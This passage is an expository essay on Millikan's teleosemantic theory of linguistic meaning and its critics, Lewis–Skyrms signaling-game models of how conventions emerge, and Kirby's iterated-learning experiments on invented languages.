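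Lies depend on the loop but don't help to maintain it. A used-car dealer who falsely says that a car has had one careful owner relies on his customer to believe him, as hearers normally do. The lie may win him a sale, but it gives her no reason to believe such a claim again. She keeps believing people because other statements have been true and useful to her. So even if lies were very common, producing false beliefs could not be the stabilizing function of the indicative.

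Speakers and hearers stop reinforcing each other's use of a sign if it fails too often or if its failures do too much harm. If a shop puts up a "Last day of sale" sign every morning, its regular customers will soon learn that the sign isn't worth reading and ignore it. The owner may keep putting it up because it still attracts passers-by.

### The speaker's purpose and the function of the form

Someone who says "Open the door" normally wants the hearer to open the door. But she may have put a booby trap above it and only want to set off the trap, or she may be rehearsing a play and would be annoyed if anyone got up. According to Millikan, if she doesn't intend the hearer to open the door, her utterance has two opposing functions. One is to get the hearer to open the door, which comes from the history of the imperative and of the words "open" and "door". The other comes from what she is trying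 to do.

Millikan uses functions to distinguish conventional content from speaker's meaning. The speaker's purpose gives her utterance a derived function, like that of the chameleon's new pattern, while the form keeps the function it already had. The two functions match in the cases that keep a form in circulation, because the speaker wants the effect that the form is for. They differ when the speaker lies or has misunderstood a word. A speaker who thinks "enervating" means "energising" and calls her morning swim enervating has told people that it tires her out, although she meant the opposite.

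Millikan doesn't think there is always a fact about which function decides what the speaker has done. If an armed robber smiles and says, "I entreat you to hand over your money," his words have the function of an entreaty, but he is using them to make a threat. Millikan thinks we can say either that he has entreated his victim or that he hasn't, provided we don't mislead anyone. But someone who says sarcastically that a lecture was thrilling clearly hasn't told anyone that it was. Millikan suggests that this is because sarcasm is itself a conventional device, which overrides the usual function of the words.

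### From function to truth conditions

A form can have a function without having content that could be true or false. "Hello!" has the function of greeting people, but nobody can say it falsely. Hearts also have functions, but they aren't about anything. Millikan therefore explains a sign's content by how the sign performs its function, not by a special function of representing things. How it performs that function must depend on a correspondence between the sign and something else. In the bee's dance, this correspondence is the mapping rule that gives the dance its content.

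To find the mapping rule for "It is raining", we begin with the hearers who responded to it in the usual way and benefited. They formed a belief and acted on it by taking umbrellas, bringing in the washing or cancelling picnics. We then ask what had to be true for these actions to help them in the way they did. The answer is that it was raining, at about the time and place of the utterance. Other sentences, times and places vary systematically with the conditions that had to hold:

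| Sentence | Where and when someone says it | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| "It is raining" | Leeds, noon | Rain in Leeds at noon |
| "It is raining" | Leeds, six o'clock | Rain in Leeds at six o'clock |
| "It is raining" | Cork, noon | Rain in Cork at noon |
| "It is snowing" | Leeds, noon | Snow in Leeds at noon |

The rule pairs an utterance of "It is raining" at place p and time t with rain at that place and time. That state of affairs is the utterance's truth condition.

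Now suppose Ann has mistaken the spray from a neighbour's sprinkler for rain. She has copied the same words from the same lineages, and Ben responds by believing them. The rule still pairs her words with rain here and now, because it depends on earlier successful cases. There is no rain, so her sentence is false. On the crude causal theory, "It is raining" would mean something like "there is rain or a sprinkler", because both cause people to say it. On Millikan's account, the meaning doesn't include sprinklers, because they don't explain how the sentence has helped hearers.

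The same test explains why the sentence is about rain rather than the speaker's beliefs. In most successful cases, the speaker believed it was raining. But the hearer would have stayed dry even if she had only guessed correctly, and he would have carried an umbrella for nothing if she had believed it and been wrong. Her belief mattered to his success only because it was usually right about the weather.

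Success can also be accidental. In an example from the philosopher Justine Kingsbury, someone wrongly thinks it is going to rain and takes her umbrella, which then protects her from the spray of a burst water pipe. Her false belief has helped to satisfy her desire to stay dry. True beliefs can also fail to help, for example if you are tied to a railway track and know that a train is coming. So the truth condition of a belief or sentence is the condition that appears in the general explanation of how beliefs or sentences of that form have done their job, not simply whatever would make it useful on a given occasion. In Kingsbury's example that condition is rain, even though a burst pipe made the belief useful.

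Millikan describes the function of the indicative as producing true beliefs and uses that function to explain truth. She avoids circularity by explaining the truth conditions of beliefs separately, in terms of what beliefs do for the believer. For example, my belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help me keep dry in the normal way only if there is an umbrella there. Her account of statements therefore relies on her account of beliefs, and anyone who rejects her account of beliefs will find it incomplete.

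For commands, the mapping rule works in the other direction. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the same list of groceries could be a shopping list or an inventory. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake, but if an inventory doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. "Open the door" is like the shopping list because its function is to bring about the state of affairs the rule pairs with it, whereas "The door is open" can serve its function only if that state of affairs already holds.

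Some signs both describe a situation and direct a response. When a hen calls her chicks to food, she tells them that there is food and also tells them to come. Millikan calls these signs "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One of her human examples is "No, Johnny, we don't eat peas with our fingers", which describes what people do and directs Johnny to do the same.

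Millikan starts with whole sentences because usually only a complete sentence has a truth condition. "Dog" refers to dogs because replacing it with "cat" changes a sentence's truth condition in the same way across sentences.

### When usage changes

Words often come to do something different from what they did for their first users. In Old English, "deor", the ancestor of "deer", meant a wild animal of any kind. By the fifteenth century people commonly used the word for the antlered animals we now call deer, though the older use survived for a while. In *King Lear*, Edgar, disguised as a beggar, claims to have lived on "mice and rats, and such small deer". Today, someone who points at a rat and says "That's a deer" has said something false.

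The word "deer" creates a problem for any theory that bases content on history. For centuries, people kept copying the word because it helped them talk about animals in general, and the modern word descends from theirs. If the whole lineage determined its function, "deer" might still be partly about other animals, such as rats.

An organ's function can change over time. The ancestors of penguins used their wings to fly, but penguins use theirs to swim. In *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function depends on what explains its survival in the recent past, however it first arose. If we apply this to words, "deer" has the function of making hearers think of deer, because that effect has kept speakers and hearers using the word in recent generations.

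The proposal doesn't specify how recent the relevant history has to be, and this probably differs between words. An everyday word could acquire a new function within a few years, while a rare technical term might take much longer. The proposal also implies that content changes more slowly than use. If everyone started calling foxes "deer" tomorrow, their first statements would be false under the existing convention, even if everyone understood them. Later statements would be true only after the new use had begun to explain why people kept saying "deer".

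On Millikan's account, such a change can begin with speakers who use an expression in a new way and rely on hearers to work out what they want. If hearers oblige often enough, speakers start to copy the whole pattern, and hearers start to respond without having to work it out. Millikan compares the result to a dead metaphor and, in a passage that Borg quotes, calls the transition to conventional use "a gradual, largely statistical matter". During the transition a word may well have both its old and its new function, so in the late Middle Ages there may have been no definite answer to whether a rat was a deer.

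### Understanding by inference

In *Evolution, communication, and the proper function of language*, Origgi and Sperber (2000) accept Millikan's notion of a proper function but think she is wrong about which effect keeps words in use. In their main example, Julia puts a piece of cheesecake in front of Henry and says, "Eat!" If he clearly wants it but is too polite to start, she is giving him permission. If he has little appetite, she is encouraging him, and in other circumstances she could be giving an order. If he had ordered a very thick stout, she could say "Eat!" as a joke about the beer.

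The word's conventional content leaves even more open than this. If Henry took the cheesecake home, froze it and ate it a month later, he would have complied with the literal meaning of "Eat!", but he would not have understood Julia. Origgi and Sperber conclude that he has to infer what she means from the word and the situation. Since the same word leads to so many different beliefs and actions, they think no belief or action can be the reliable response that keeps it in use.

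They propose instead that a word's stabilizing function is to give the hearer evidence of what the speaker means, which he combines with whatever else he knows. The imperative, for example, indicates only that some action is desirable in some way, and the hearer works out for whom and how strongly. Hearers do this much more regularly than they obey, since Henry can understand that Julia is encouraging him to eat the cake and still leave it.

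*Conventions and belief-desire psychology*, a section of Pierre Jacob's *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, points out that Millikan can reply that something can have a function without performing it reliably. The blink reflex usually does nothing useful, and people can often ignore commands without changing what the imperative is for. There is also reason to think that understanding alone could not keep speakers and hearers using a sign. If hearers always worked out what speakers meant but never gained true beliefs or anything else from it, they would have no reason to keep listening. A sign can have a series of functions, as the bee's dance does when it stimulates the watching bees, sends them off in a certain direction and so gets them to nectar. Giving evidence of the speaker's meaning could be an early function in such a series, and producing true beliefs a later one.

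This reply doesn't explain how Henry gets from "Eat!" to the right response. To explain this, Millikan says that there are far more conventions than we tend to notice, and that the hearer identifies the lineage from which the speaker copied a form. Origgi and Sperber object that nearly every expression would then have a huge number of senses, and that Millikan says only that hearers choose between them "by one means or another". Their objection seems strong for jokes like the one about the stout, because people invent such jokes all the time.

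Even "It is raining" raises this difficulty, because it doesn't mention a place. Millikan holds that convention supplies the place of utterance, which is why it would sound like a joke to say "It's raining", wait for someone to ask where, and answer "In Tahiti". But elsewhere in his essay, in *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?*, Jacob imagines a speaker in Paris who says "It is raining" on the phone and means that it is raining in Chicago. Borg adds that the exchange about Tahiti would be quite normal between people reading the world weather report just before a holiday there.

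One could revise the mapping rule to refer to the place under discussion. It would then give the right result for Chicago and Tahiti, but hearers would have to work out which place that was, sometimes by considering what the speaker had in mind. Jacob makes the same point about "Everyone is asleep", which nobody takes to be about everyone in the universe.

Millikan resists this because she thinks that understanding speech is normally a way of perceiving the world. She writes that rain sounds one way on a roof, another on snow, and another when it reaches us through English. Jacob replies that someone who sees a cup on a table also sees its shape and its position relative to himself, but someone who is only told about the cup may learn neither. People also can't perceive that there is no greatest whole number, although they can easily tell each other so.

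The disagreement is smaller for the content of individual words. Origgi and Sperber accept that "eat" has a meaning of its own that speakers and hearers share, and that this is sometimes exactly what the speaker means. They deny that this meaning, together with grammar, usually settles what a whole utterance conveys. The loop can therefore explain the conventional content of "eat" or "rain" even if hearers still have to infer what the speaker means by the word.

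### Conflicting interests

Speakers don't always want what is good for their hearers. Origgi and Sperber compare Millikan's hearers to people under hypnosis, who believe whatever the hypnotist says and would be easy to exploit. They argue that real hearers first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it, based on how much they trust the speaker. Jacob agrees that these are separate steps, and argues that Millikan underestimates how far the interests of speakers and hearers diverge.

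Millikan replies, in a passage Jacob quotes, that social cooperation mostly benefits everyone involved, so its evolution is not mysterious. This reply is too brief, since people have reasons to lie and often benefit unequally from honesty. But the loop requires less agreement than she implies. She allows that speakers and hearers can share an immediate interest, such as the hearer's having a true belief, while their ulterior motives conflict. A firm may truthfully announce a price cut to take customers from its competitors, who still benefit from hearing about it early. Hearers also help sustain the loop by checking what they hear, which makes lying less rewarding. Conflicts of interest still limit which signs can survive, and game theorists have studied those limits in formal models.

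Jacob also objects to Millikan's view of belief-desire psychology, our practice of explaining and predicting what people do from what they believe and want. Millikan thinks we use it mainly to explain behaviour afterwards, and that we usually predict what others will do just by expecting them to follow local conventions. Jacob replies that a willingness to conform isn't enough, because people must first learn what conforming involves. A newcomer to a country, for example, may be eager to follow its customs without knowing what they are.

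Millikan explains this learning by saying that people fit their behaviour to each other's, as Jan fitted her bolt to Jim's nut. Jacob grants that this works well for understanding speech, which children manage long before they can speak. But a child who learns to say "dog" has to imitate the sound, and Jacob argues that young children imitate people by recognising that those people are trying to communicate something. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has questioned whether fitting one's behaviour to someone else's produces conventions at all. If I do whatever works best given what you do, my choice doesn't look arbitrary. Millikan can answer that our joint behaviour is arbitrary, since we could have settled into a different pattern that suited us equally well.

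If Jacob is right about children, Millikan is wrong to say that people can normally learn and understand language without considering what others intend. Her account of function would be unaffected, because it requires hearers to respond in the right way often enough, whether by habit or by thinking about the speaker's mind.

### Selection in biology and in language

Emma Borg mainly questions whether Millikan's notion of function can give words a definite content. In a footnote, she suspects that the deeper problem is that the idea of what something "is selected for" may not extend properly from biology to language. Millikan can reply that her definition of proper function, which covers words as well as organs, requires only that an effect of earlier items explains why later ones exist. The word "dog" seems to meet this requirement, since people would almost certainly stop using it if it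 no longer directed hearers' minds to dogs.

But a word could have a function in this sense without having the exact content we think it has. Borg's example is a mother bird that releases food when she sees her chick's open mouth. We could equally describe what she sees as a concave space in the chick's face, or as the place where food must go if the chick is to survive. Which description we choose doesn't matter to the survival of the species, but it does matter to the meaning of an English sentence about the chick's mouth, because "mouth" doesn't mean "concave space in a chick's face".

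We could separate these descriptions by looking at other sentences that use "mouth", such as one about putting a dummy back in a baby's mouth, where the description about chicks would be wrong. Borg anticipates this answer and asks how we know that the same word occurs in both sentences, since Millikan doesn't identify words by their sound or spelling. Millikan could reply that both uses belong to the same lineage, because speakers copied them from the same earlier uses. This seems a good answer for ordinary nouns, but in unusual cases it may be hard to establish that speakers did copy the word from the same earlier uses.

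Borg develops the problem with an example of Grice's. A driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells her, "There is a garage around the corner." The driver will take this to mean that the garage is open. That could be part of the sentence's conventional content or something she infers. Millikan ties the function of a sign to a domain, a part of the world in which the sign works in a certain way. The sentence regularly conveys that the garage is open if the domain is conversations with drivers who have run out of petrol, but not if it is English conversation in general. Borg argues that Millikan needs an independent way to identify domains, because otherwise we can choose one that gives whatever content we like.

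Weight of precedent offers a partial solution. A driver given directions to a garage would conclude that it was open even if she had never heard of anyone else being given such directions, since the remark would otherwise be useless to her. Her conclusion doesn't depend on how earlier drivers responded, so it isn't part of a convention, however often drivers reach it. But she could not have worked out from the situation alone that the sound "garage" has anything to do with garages.

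This test is harder to apply to small words such as "or". Borg cites experiments in which children and adults hear "Emile is wearing a hat or a scarf" and see that Emile is wearing both. Children tend to judge the sentence true, while adults tend to judge it false. The adults may be inferring each time that a speaker who meant "both" would have said "and", or they may have learned from precedent that "or" excludes "both". Millikan accepts that the boundary between convention and inference is vague, so she can say there is no definite answer. Borg worries that this would blur the difference between lying and misleading. Suppose someone knows that Emile is wearing both and says "a hat or a scarf" to deceive. If it is indefinite whether "or" excludes "both", it is also indefinite whether he has lied or only misled. That seems acceptable for "or", where people do disagree, but it would be a serious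 problem if the same were true of most sentences.

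## A mathematical model of signals gaining content

The loop between speakers and hearers explains why people keep using a sign that already works, but not how a sign starts to work. A speaker gains nothing from a form that nobody understands, and a hearer gains nothing from responding to a form that speakers use at random. David Lewis described a simple game that isolates this problem, and later work shows that success and copying can solve it without prior agreement.

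### The signaling game

Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) note in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that Lewis began with cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, "one if by land, two if by sea". In 1775, American rebels used lanterns in a Boston church tower to report which way British troops were coming.

The simplest signaling game has two equally likely states of the world, such as an attack by land and an attack by sea. A sender sees which state holds and sends one of two signals, such as one lantern or two. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts, such as defending the road or defending the shore. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act matches the state, and 0 if it doesn't.

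Two codes always succeed. In one, the sender shows one lantern for land and two for sea, and the receiver responds accordingly. The other swaps the lanterns. Lewis called each code a signaling system. Sender and receiver both get 1 if they use the same code and 0 if they use opposite codes, so they are in the same position as the two drivers on the narrow road.

Lewis thought rational people would keep to an established code because of what they all knew about each other. He also thought a code could become established because it stood out from the alternatives. For example, someone who discovers a patch of quicksand could warn others by sinking a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger sets out objections to both ideas in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (2007). It is unclear how people could know so much about each other without already being able to communicate. Often no code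 stands out, as with the lanterns. And the scarecrow works only if passers-by already understand that it stands for a person.

Brian Skyrms dropped the assumption that the players are rational in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* and earlier work. He considered large populations in which successful behaviour spreads, whether or not anyone knows why it succeeds.

### How one code takes over

Suppose many senders and receivers meet in random pairs. Let x be the share of senders who use "one for land", and y the share of receivers who read the lanterns that way. Everyone else uses the opposite code. A sender who uses "one for land" succeeds whenever she meets a receiver who uses the same code, so her average payoff is y. A sender with the opposite code gets 1 − y on average. The average payoff over all senders is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

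The replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection, makes each type grow in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For senders this gives

dx/dt = x[y − xy − (1 − x)(1 − y)] = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

and the same reasoning for receivers gives

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

These equations can also describe imitation. Suppose a sender sometimes compares herself with another sender, chosen at random, and tends to switch codes if the other has done better. She can switch only if they use different codes, and the factor x(1 − x) reflects how often that happens. The factor 2y − 1 is the difference between the two codes' success rates, y and 1 − y. So "one for land" spreads among senders when more than half of the receivers read it, and among receivers when more than half of the senders use it.

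Three starting points show what can happen:

| x at the start | y at the start | dx/dt | dy/dt | Code that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.024 | 0.0495 | One for land |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.024 | −0.0495 | One for sea |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.096 | 0.042 | One for sea |

In the first row, both shares are above one half, so each makes the other grow until everyone uses "one for land". The receivers change faster at first because the senders are further from an even split. The second row is the mirror image of the first, so everyone ends up using "one for sea". In the third row, most senders use "one for land" but most receivers don't. The senders change faster, and once their share falls below one half, the receivers also turn towards "one for sea". In general, "one for land" wins if x + y starts above 1, and "one for sea" wins if it starts below 1.

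Which code wins is therefore arbitrary, since it depends only on a slight majority at the start. Once everyone uses "one for land", the code persists because a sender or receiver who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. Even if a tenth of each group switched, the remaining nine tenths would do better, and the minority would shrink again. Each code is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone does worse. Huttegger defines a convention as a strict Nash equilibrium that a population follows when at least one other was available. This definition keeps the arbitrariness in Lewis's but drops the requirement of common knowledge.

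The process also fits Millikan's definition of a proper function. Senders show one lantern for an attack by land because earlier senders who did so got receivers to defend the road.

The imitation reading suits speakers better than hearers, who, according to Millikan, mostly learn their responses from their own successes. But individual learning can have the same result. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a sender who has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for the signals. In the usual version, she draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends that signal. If the receiver does the right thing, she puts the ball back with another of the same kind. The receiver learns the same way, with an urn for each signal and balls that stand for acts. Argiento and colleagues proved that, with two equally likely states, this kind of learning leads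 to a signaling system with probability 1.

The equations above leave out people who don't signal at all, such as a sender who shows one lantern whatever happens or a receiver who always defends the road. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009) included these strategies in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* and found that nearly every starting point still leads to a signaling system. In a population where nobody pays attention to lanterns, everyone succeeds half the time. If a few people start to use a code, they still succeed half the time with the others but always succeed with each other, so the code spreads.

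### How much information a signal carries

Skyrms measures a signal's content by how much it changes the probabilities of the states. The signal doesn't have to cause this change. It only has to be evidence, as *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* explains. The information that a signal carries about a state is

log₂[P(state given the signal) / P(state)]

The unit is the bit, and one bit corresponds to a doubling of the state's probability. A signal's whole content is the list of these numbers, one for each state. If a share x of senders use "one for land", then the probability of an attack by land, given one lantern, is x. Without the lantern it was 1/2. One lantern therefore carries the following information:

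| x | Bits about land | Bits about sea |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | −0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| 1 | 1 | −∞ |

When the codes are equally common, the lantern carries no information. As one code spreads, the lantern becomes stronger evidence of an attack by land, until it rules out an attack by sea, which the measure represents as minus infinity. If the other code had spread, the same lantern would have become evidence of an attack by sea. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) attributes to Skyrms the view that meaning arises in this way, as a population breaks the symmetry between equivalent codes by settling on one.

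The measure depends on what senders do but not on what receivers do, since y doesn't appear in it. If all senders used "one for land" and all receivers read the lanterns the other way, every receiver would defend the wrong place, but one lantern would still carry a full bit of information about land. The measure is therefore useful for describing evidence, but it leaves out half of what Millikan thinks gives a sign its content.

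### When perfect signaling doesn't evolve

In 1996, Skyrms wrote that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty". He later withdrew the claim because it holds only for the simplest game.

Suppose nine attacks in ten come by land. A receiver who always defends the road is right 90 per cent of the time without looking at the lanterns. Suppose all receivers do this, and half the senders always show one lantern while the other half always show two. If a few receivers start to read the lanterns as a code, they will be right only half the time, because nearly all senders show the same number of lanterns however the attack is coming. A few senders who start to use a code will make almost no difference, because hardly anyone is looking, so neither habit can spread. Huttegger proved that whenever two states are unequally likely, some range of starting points leads to an outcome without perfect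 signaling. The range grows as the states become more unequal, but the loss from ignoring signals shrinks, since receivers who always prepare for the likelier state are then nearly always right.

Skyrms describes several things that make signaling more likely to evolve:

- If a small, equal proportion of senders and receivers try out strategies at random, signaling always evolves until the likelier state has a probability of between 0.78 and 0.79. If receivers experiment twice as often as senders, signaling evolves however unequal the states are.
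- High stakes can make up for a state's rarity, as they do with shouts of "Fire!".
- People may mostly meet others who behave as they do, so that new users of a code often meet each other. In one case Skyrms worked out, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, signaling could displace an established habit of ignoring signals once this tendency reached about 0.45, on a scale from 0 for random meetings to 1 for meetings only with one's own type.

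With three or more states, perfect signaling can fail to evolve even if the states are equally likely. Suppose that troops can also come by river, and that senders can show one, two or three lanterns. The population might settle into a pattern where senders show one lantern for both land and river, and either two or three for sea. Receivers who see two or three lanterns prepare for the sea. Of those who see one, some prepare for land and others for the river. Receivers are always right about the sea, and on average they are right two thirds of the time. Game theorists call this partial pooling, because senders use the same signal for some states but not all.

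This pattern is hard to improve on, even though two signals do the same job. A sender who started showing two lanterns for the river would always fail, because receivers take two lanterns to mean the sea, whereas one lantern would work with some receivers. Receivers also have no reason to change as long as senders use both two and three lanterns for the sea.

Huttegger proved that, with three or more states, a range of starting points leads to patterns like this one. Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, independently reached the same conclusion and worked out which kinds of ambiguity can last. One signal can keep standing for two states, and so can a pair of signals that both stand for the same state. But a signal can't remain unused while there is a state that receivers never infer, because it could then come to stand for that state. Populations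 can therefore escape partial pooling. While senders use two and three lanterns interchangeably, the proportions can drift. If senders happen to stop using three lanterns, and receivers who see one lantern happen to agree on land, three lanterns can become the signal for the river.

Huttegger and colleagues ran simulations to see how often partial pooling occurs. With three equally likely states and populations large enough to ignore chance, about 4.7 per cent of random starting points ended in partial pooling, and the rest ended in a signaling system. The researchers also simulated smaller populations. At each step, one sender and one receiver, chosen at random, adopted a strategy from their own group, and the strategies that were common and successful were the most likely to be adopted. In some runs, people occasionally picked a strategy at random instead, which the researchers called mutation.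 The table gives the percentage of runs that reached a signaling system, or came close to one:

| Senders (with as many receivers) | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4 | 94.2 | 98.0 |
| 1,000 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 97.8 |
| 100 | 41.4 | 62.9 | 79.5 |

Mutation helps populations escape poor codes but also causes mistakes. At a mutation rate of 5 per cent, populations with a good code succeeded only about 90 per cent of the time. Small populations do worst because a strategy can die out by chance before it spreads. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) reports that most other researchers who varied how people meet and learn also found that successful signaling usually evolves.

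Partial communication isn't much of a problem for the copying view of language, since natural languages contain plenty of ambiguous words and synonyms. But it shows that a population can keep copying a code when a better one is possible.

### Opposed interests

So far, sender and receiver have always gained or lost together. Now suppose that the sender is a British spy, who gets 1 when the receiver defends the wrong place. A spy who uses "one for land" then succeeds with probability 1 − y instead of y, so the sign of the senders' equation changes:

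dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

The receivers' equation stays the same. From the earlier start of x = 0.6 and y = 0.55, receivers still move towards reading one lantern as land, but spies move away from using it that way. Once fewer than half of the spies use that code, receivers start to abandon it too. When most receivers have abandoned it, the spies return to it. The two shares circle around one half forever. At most moments the lanterns carry some information, but neither code lasts long enough to become a convention.

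Most conflicts are less extreme. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) discusses a game from Skyrms in which the sender uses one signal for two states. If the receiver could tell the states apart, he would choose a different act in each, which would give him a payoff of 10 and the sender 2. Because he can't, he chooses a compromise that gives him 8 and the sender 10. Skyrms called this deception, because the signal raises the probability of a state that doesn't hold. Shea and colleagues think instead that the sender has only withheld information, since the receiver correctly learns that one of the two states holds and acts on that. This seems right, since a shopkeeper who says that a coat costs "under a hundred pounds" hasn't deceived anyone if it costs sixty.

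In their own example of deception, males display to attract females. A male gets a payoff of 2 if he mates and 1 if he doesn't. A female gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one, and 1 from refusing. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2.

Some bluffing can persist without destroying the signal. Suppose that a third of the males are of high quality. Then it is an equilibrium for all the high-quality males and half of the low-quality males to display, and for females to accept half of the males that display. A low-quality male who displays gets 1.5 on average but loses 0.5 by displaying, which leaves him with 1, the same as if he had not displayed. Half of the displaying males are of high quality, so a female who accepts one gets 1 on average, the same as if she had refused.

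### Informational and functional content

On Skyrms's measure, a low-quality male who displays hasn't signalled anything false. The display raises the probability that a male is of high quality from 1/3 to 1/2, which is accurate for displays in general. It doesn't rule out low quality, so the male's low quality doesn't contradict the signal.

Shea and colleagues call this kind of content informational and add a second kind, functional content. To find it, they calculate a baseline, which is what each side would get on average if receivers ignored the signals and always chose the single act that served them best. A state in which senders use the signal is part of its functional content if the receivers' response in that state gives both sides more than their baseline. If several states qualify, each has a weight that depends on how likely it is, given the signal, and on how much both sides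 gain.

In the mating example, females who ignored displays would do best to refuse every male, so the baseline is 1 for both sides. When a high-quality male displays, females accept half the time, which gives them 1.5 on average and gives him more than 1. When a low-quality male displays, the same policy gives females only 0.5. The display's functional content is therefore that the male is high-quality, so a low-quality male's display is false.

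Bluffs therefore depend on honest displays, just as lies depend on true statements in Millikan's account. Informational content can't capture this dependence on its own, because it is based on how often senders use the signal in each state, including when they bluff. Skyrms's measure has the same difficulty with error as the crude causal theory.

In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch tries to solve the problem while still using information. He proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which senders use different signals for different states. But the mating game seems to have no such equilibrium. If only high-quality males displayed, females would accept every male that did, and a low-quality male could then get 1.5 by bluffing, compared with 1 if he didn't.

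Functional content has difficulties too. Shea and colleagues admit that in some games with costly signals, both sides can do worse at equilibrium than they would without signals. Their definition then assigns the signals no content, even if senders use a different one for each state. It also applies only to populations at equilibrium, so when x is 0.6 and y is 0.55, one lantern carries information about an attack by land but has no functional content in their sense. On Millikan's account, the signal could already be acquiring a function, because the code's earlier successes are part of why it is spreading. Her account seems better suited to words like "deer", whose use can change for centuries.

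### What the model takes for granted

The model starts with a fixed list of states, signals and acts. In the example where the British come by land or by sea, everyone involved already distinguishes between the two states. The model can show how a signal becomes attached to one item on the list, but not why those are the right items. It therefore can't answer Borg's objection about the mother bird, since "mouth" and "concave space" would fit the same state, with the same payoffs.

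One lantern could mean either "The British are coming by land" or "Defend the road". In the basic game, the state and the right act always go together, so nothing in the game determines whether the signal describes the state or tells the receiver what to do. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, Huttegger argues that the meaning of signals in these games is unclear for this kind of reason, and he looks for richer games that separate the two. Millikan could answer that the lantern does both, like the hen's call to her chicks. But human languages have different forms for statements and commands, and the basic game doesn't explain why.

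The model also doesn't explain how signals could combine into sentences. Each signal has no parts and has to acquire its content separately. English speakers can make a hundred simple sentences from ten nouns and ten verbs, but in a signaling game, a hundred states would require a hundred signals, each with its own history of success. A signal for a new state would mean nothing at first, whereas English speakers can understand a new sentence immediately if they know its words and grammar. The number of possible strategies also grows very quickly with the number of states. Someone who both sends and receives has n²ⁿ possible strategies with n states, which is 16 for two states, 729 for three and 10²⁰ for ten.

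Barrett (2009) extended Lewis's game so that a population could learn to use combinations of signals to stand for states. In these "syntactic games", the population has the vocabulary and the ways of combining it from the start, so the games show how a population could put a grammar to use but don't explain how the grammar arose.

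## Experiments on conventions in groups of people and of language models

Lewis's signaling game leaves out the fact that every real word has to be learned by new people. People forget some of what they hear and fill in the rest. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied how this changes a language by passing an invented one down a chain of people.

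### Copying a language that nobody speaks

The language consisted of written labels for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, a circle or a triangle in black, blue or red, with an arrow showing whether it moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The researchers made up the first labels at random from nine syllables, so similar pictures didn't have similar labels.

The first participant in a chain saw 14 of the 27 pictures with their labels, six times each. She then typed a label for all 27, including the 13 she had never seen. Her answers became the language for the next participant, who also learned from only about half of them. The researchers ran four chains of ten participants each. The participants believed they were learning an alien language and tried to reproduce it as well as they could. None guessed that their answers would go to someone else, and many didn't notice that some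 of the test pictures were new.

Kirby and colleagues measured copying errors by counting the letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one label into another, and adjusting for length. Turning "tupin" into "tupim" takes one replacement in five letters, which gives a distance of 0.2. The maximum distance is 1, and the average error fell by about 0.75 between the start and the end of a chain. Some later participants made no errors, even on pictures whose labels they had never seen.

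They could do this because the language had changed. In one chain, the fourth participant used "tuge" for everything that moved horizontally. By the sixth, most spiralling pictures were called "poi", but blue spiralling triangles and squares were called "tupin" and red ones "tupim". By the eighth, every spiralling picture was called "poi", and the label for a bouncing picture depended only on its shape. Anyone who picked up these regularities could correctly label a picture they had never seen.

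The languages became easier to learn but less informative. All four chains stopped marking colour, and one ended with only two words for 27 pictures. One participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens".

On Millikan's account, these labels have no stabilizing function, because there were no hearers to respond to them. A label lasted if the next person could remember it or work it out. The chains therefore show that copying on its own produces regular patterns but doesn't preserve the distinctions that would make a language useful.

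The error-free participants also show how much of a language people can reconstruct. Suppose a participant writes "tuge" for a horizontally moving red circle that wasn't among her 14 pictures. She has copied the word and its link with horizontal movement from the other pictures, and reconstructed the label for this one. She would have written "tuge" even if the previous participant had called the circle something else. The exceptions disappeared much as we would expect from Sperber's attractors, since a learner who missed an exception replaced it with the regular form.

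### What communication adds

In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues made one change. If a label stood for several pictures, they kept only one of those pictures, chosen at random, in the next participant's training set. An ambiguous label could still appear in someone's answers, but the next person would never learn that it was ambiguous. The table gives the number of different words in each of the four chains:

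| | Start | After 5 people | After 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the filter** | 27, 27, 27, 27 | 4, 6, 5, 11 | 2, 4, 5, 4 |
| **With the filter** | 27, 27, 27, 27 | 21, 16, 17, 17 | 16, 12, 12, 23 |

The filtered languages kept many more words and still became easier to learn, with the average error falling by about 0.43. In the clearest case, the ninth participant's labels each had one part for colour, one for shape and one for movement, except "renana", the label for a bouncing red circle. This pattern had appeared by the sixth participant and lasted to the end of the chain, although some of the parts changed.

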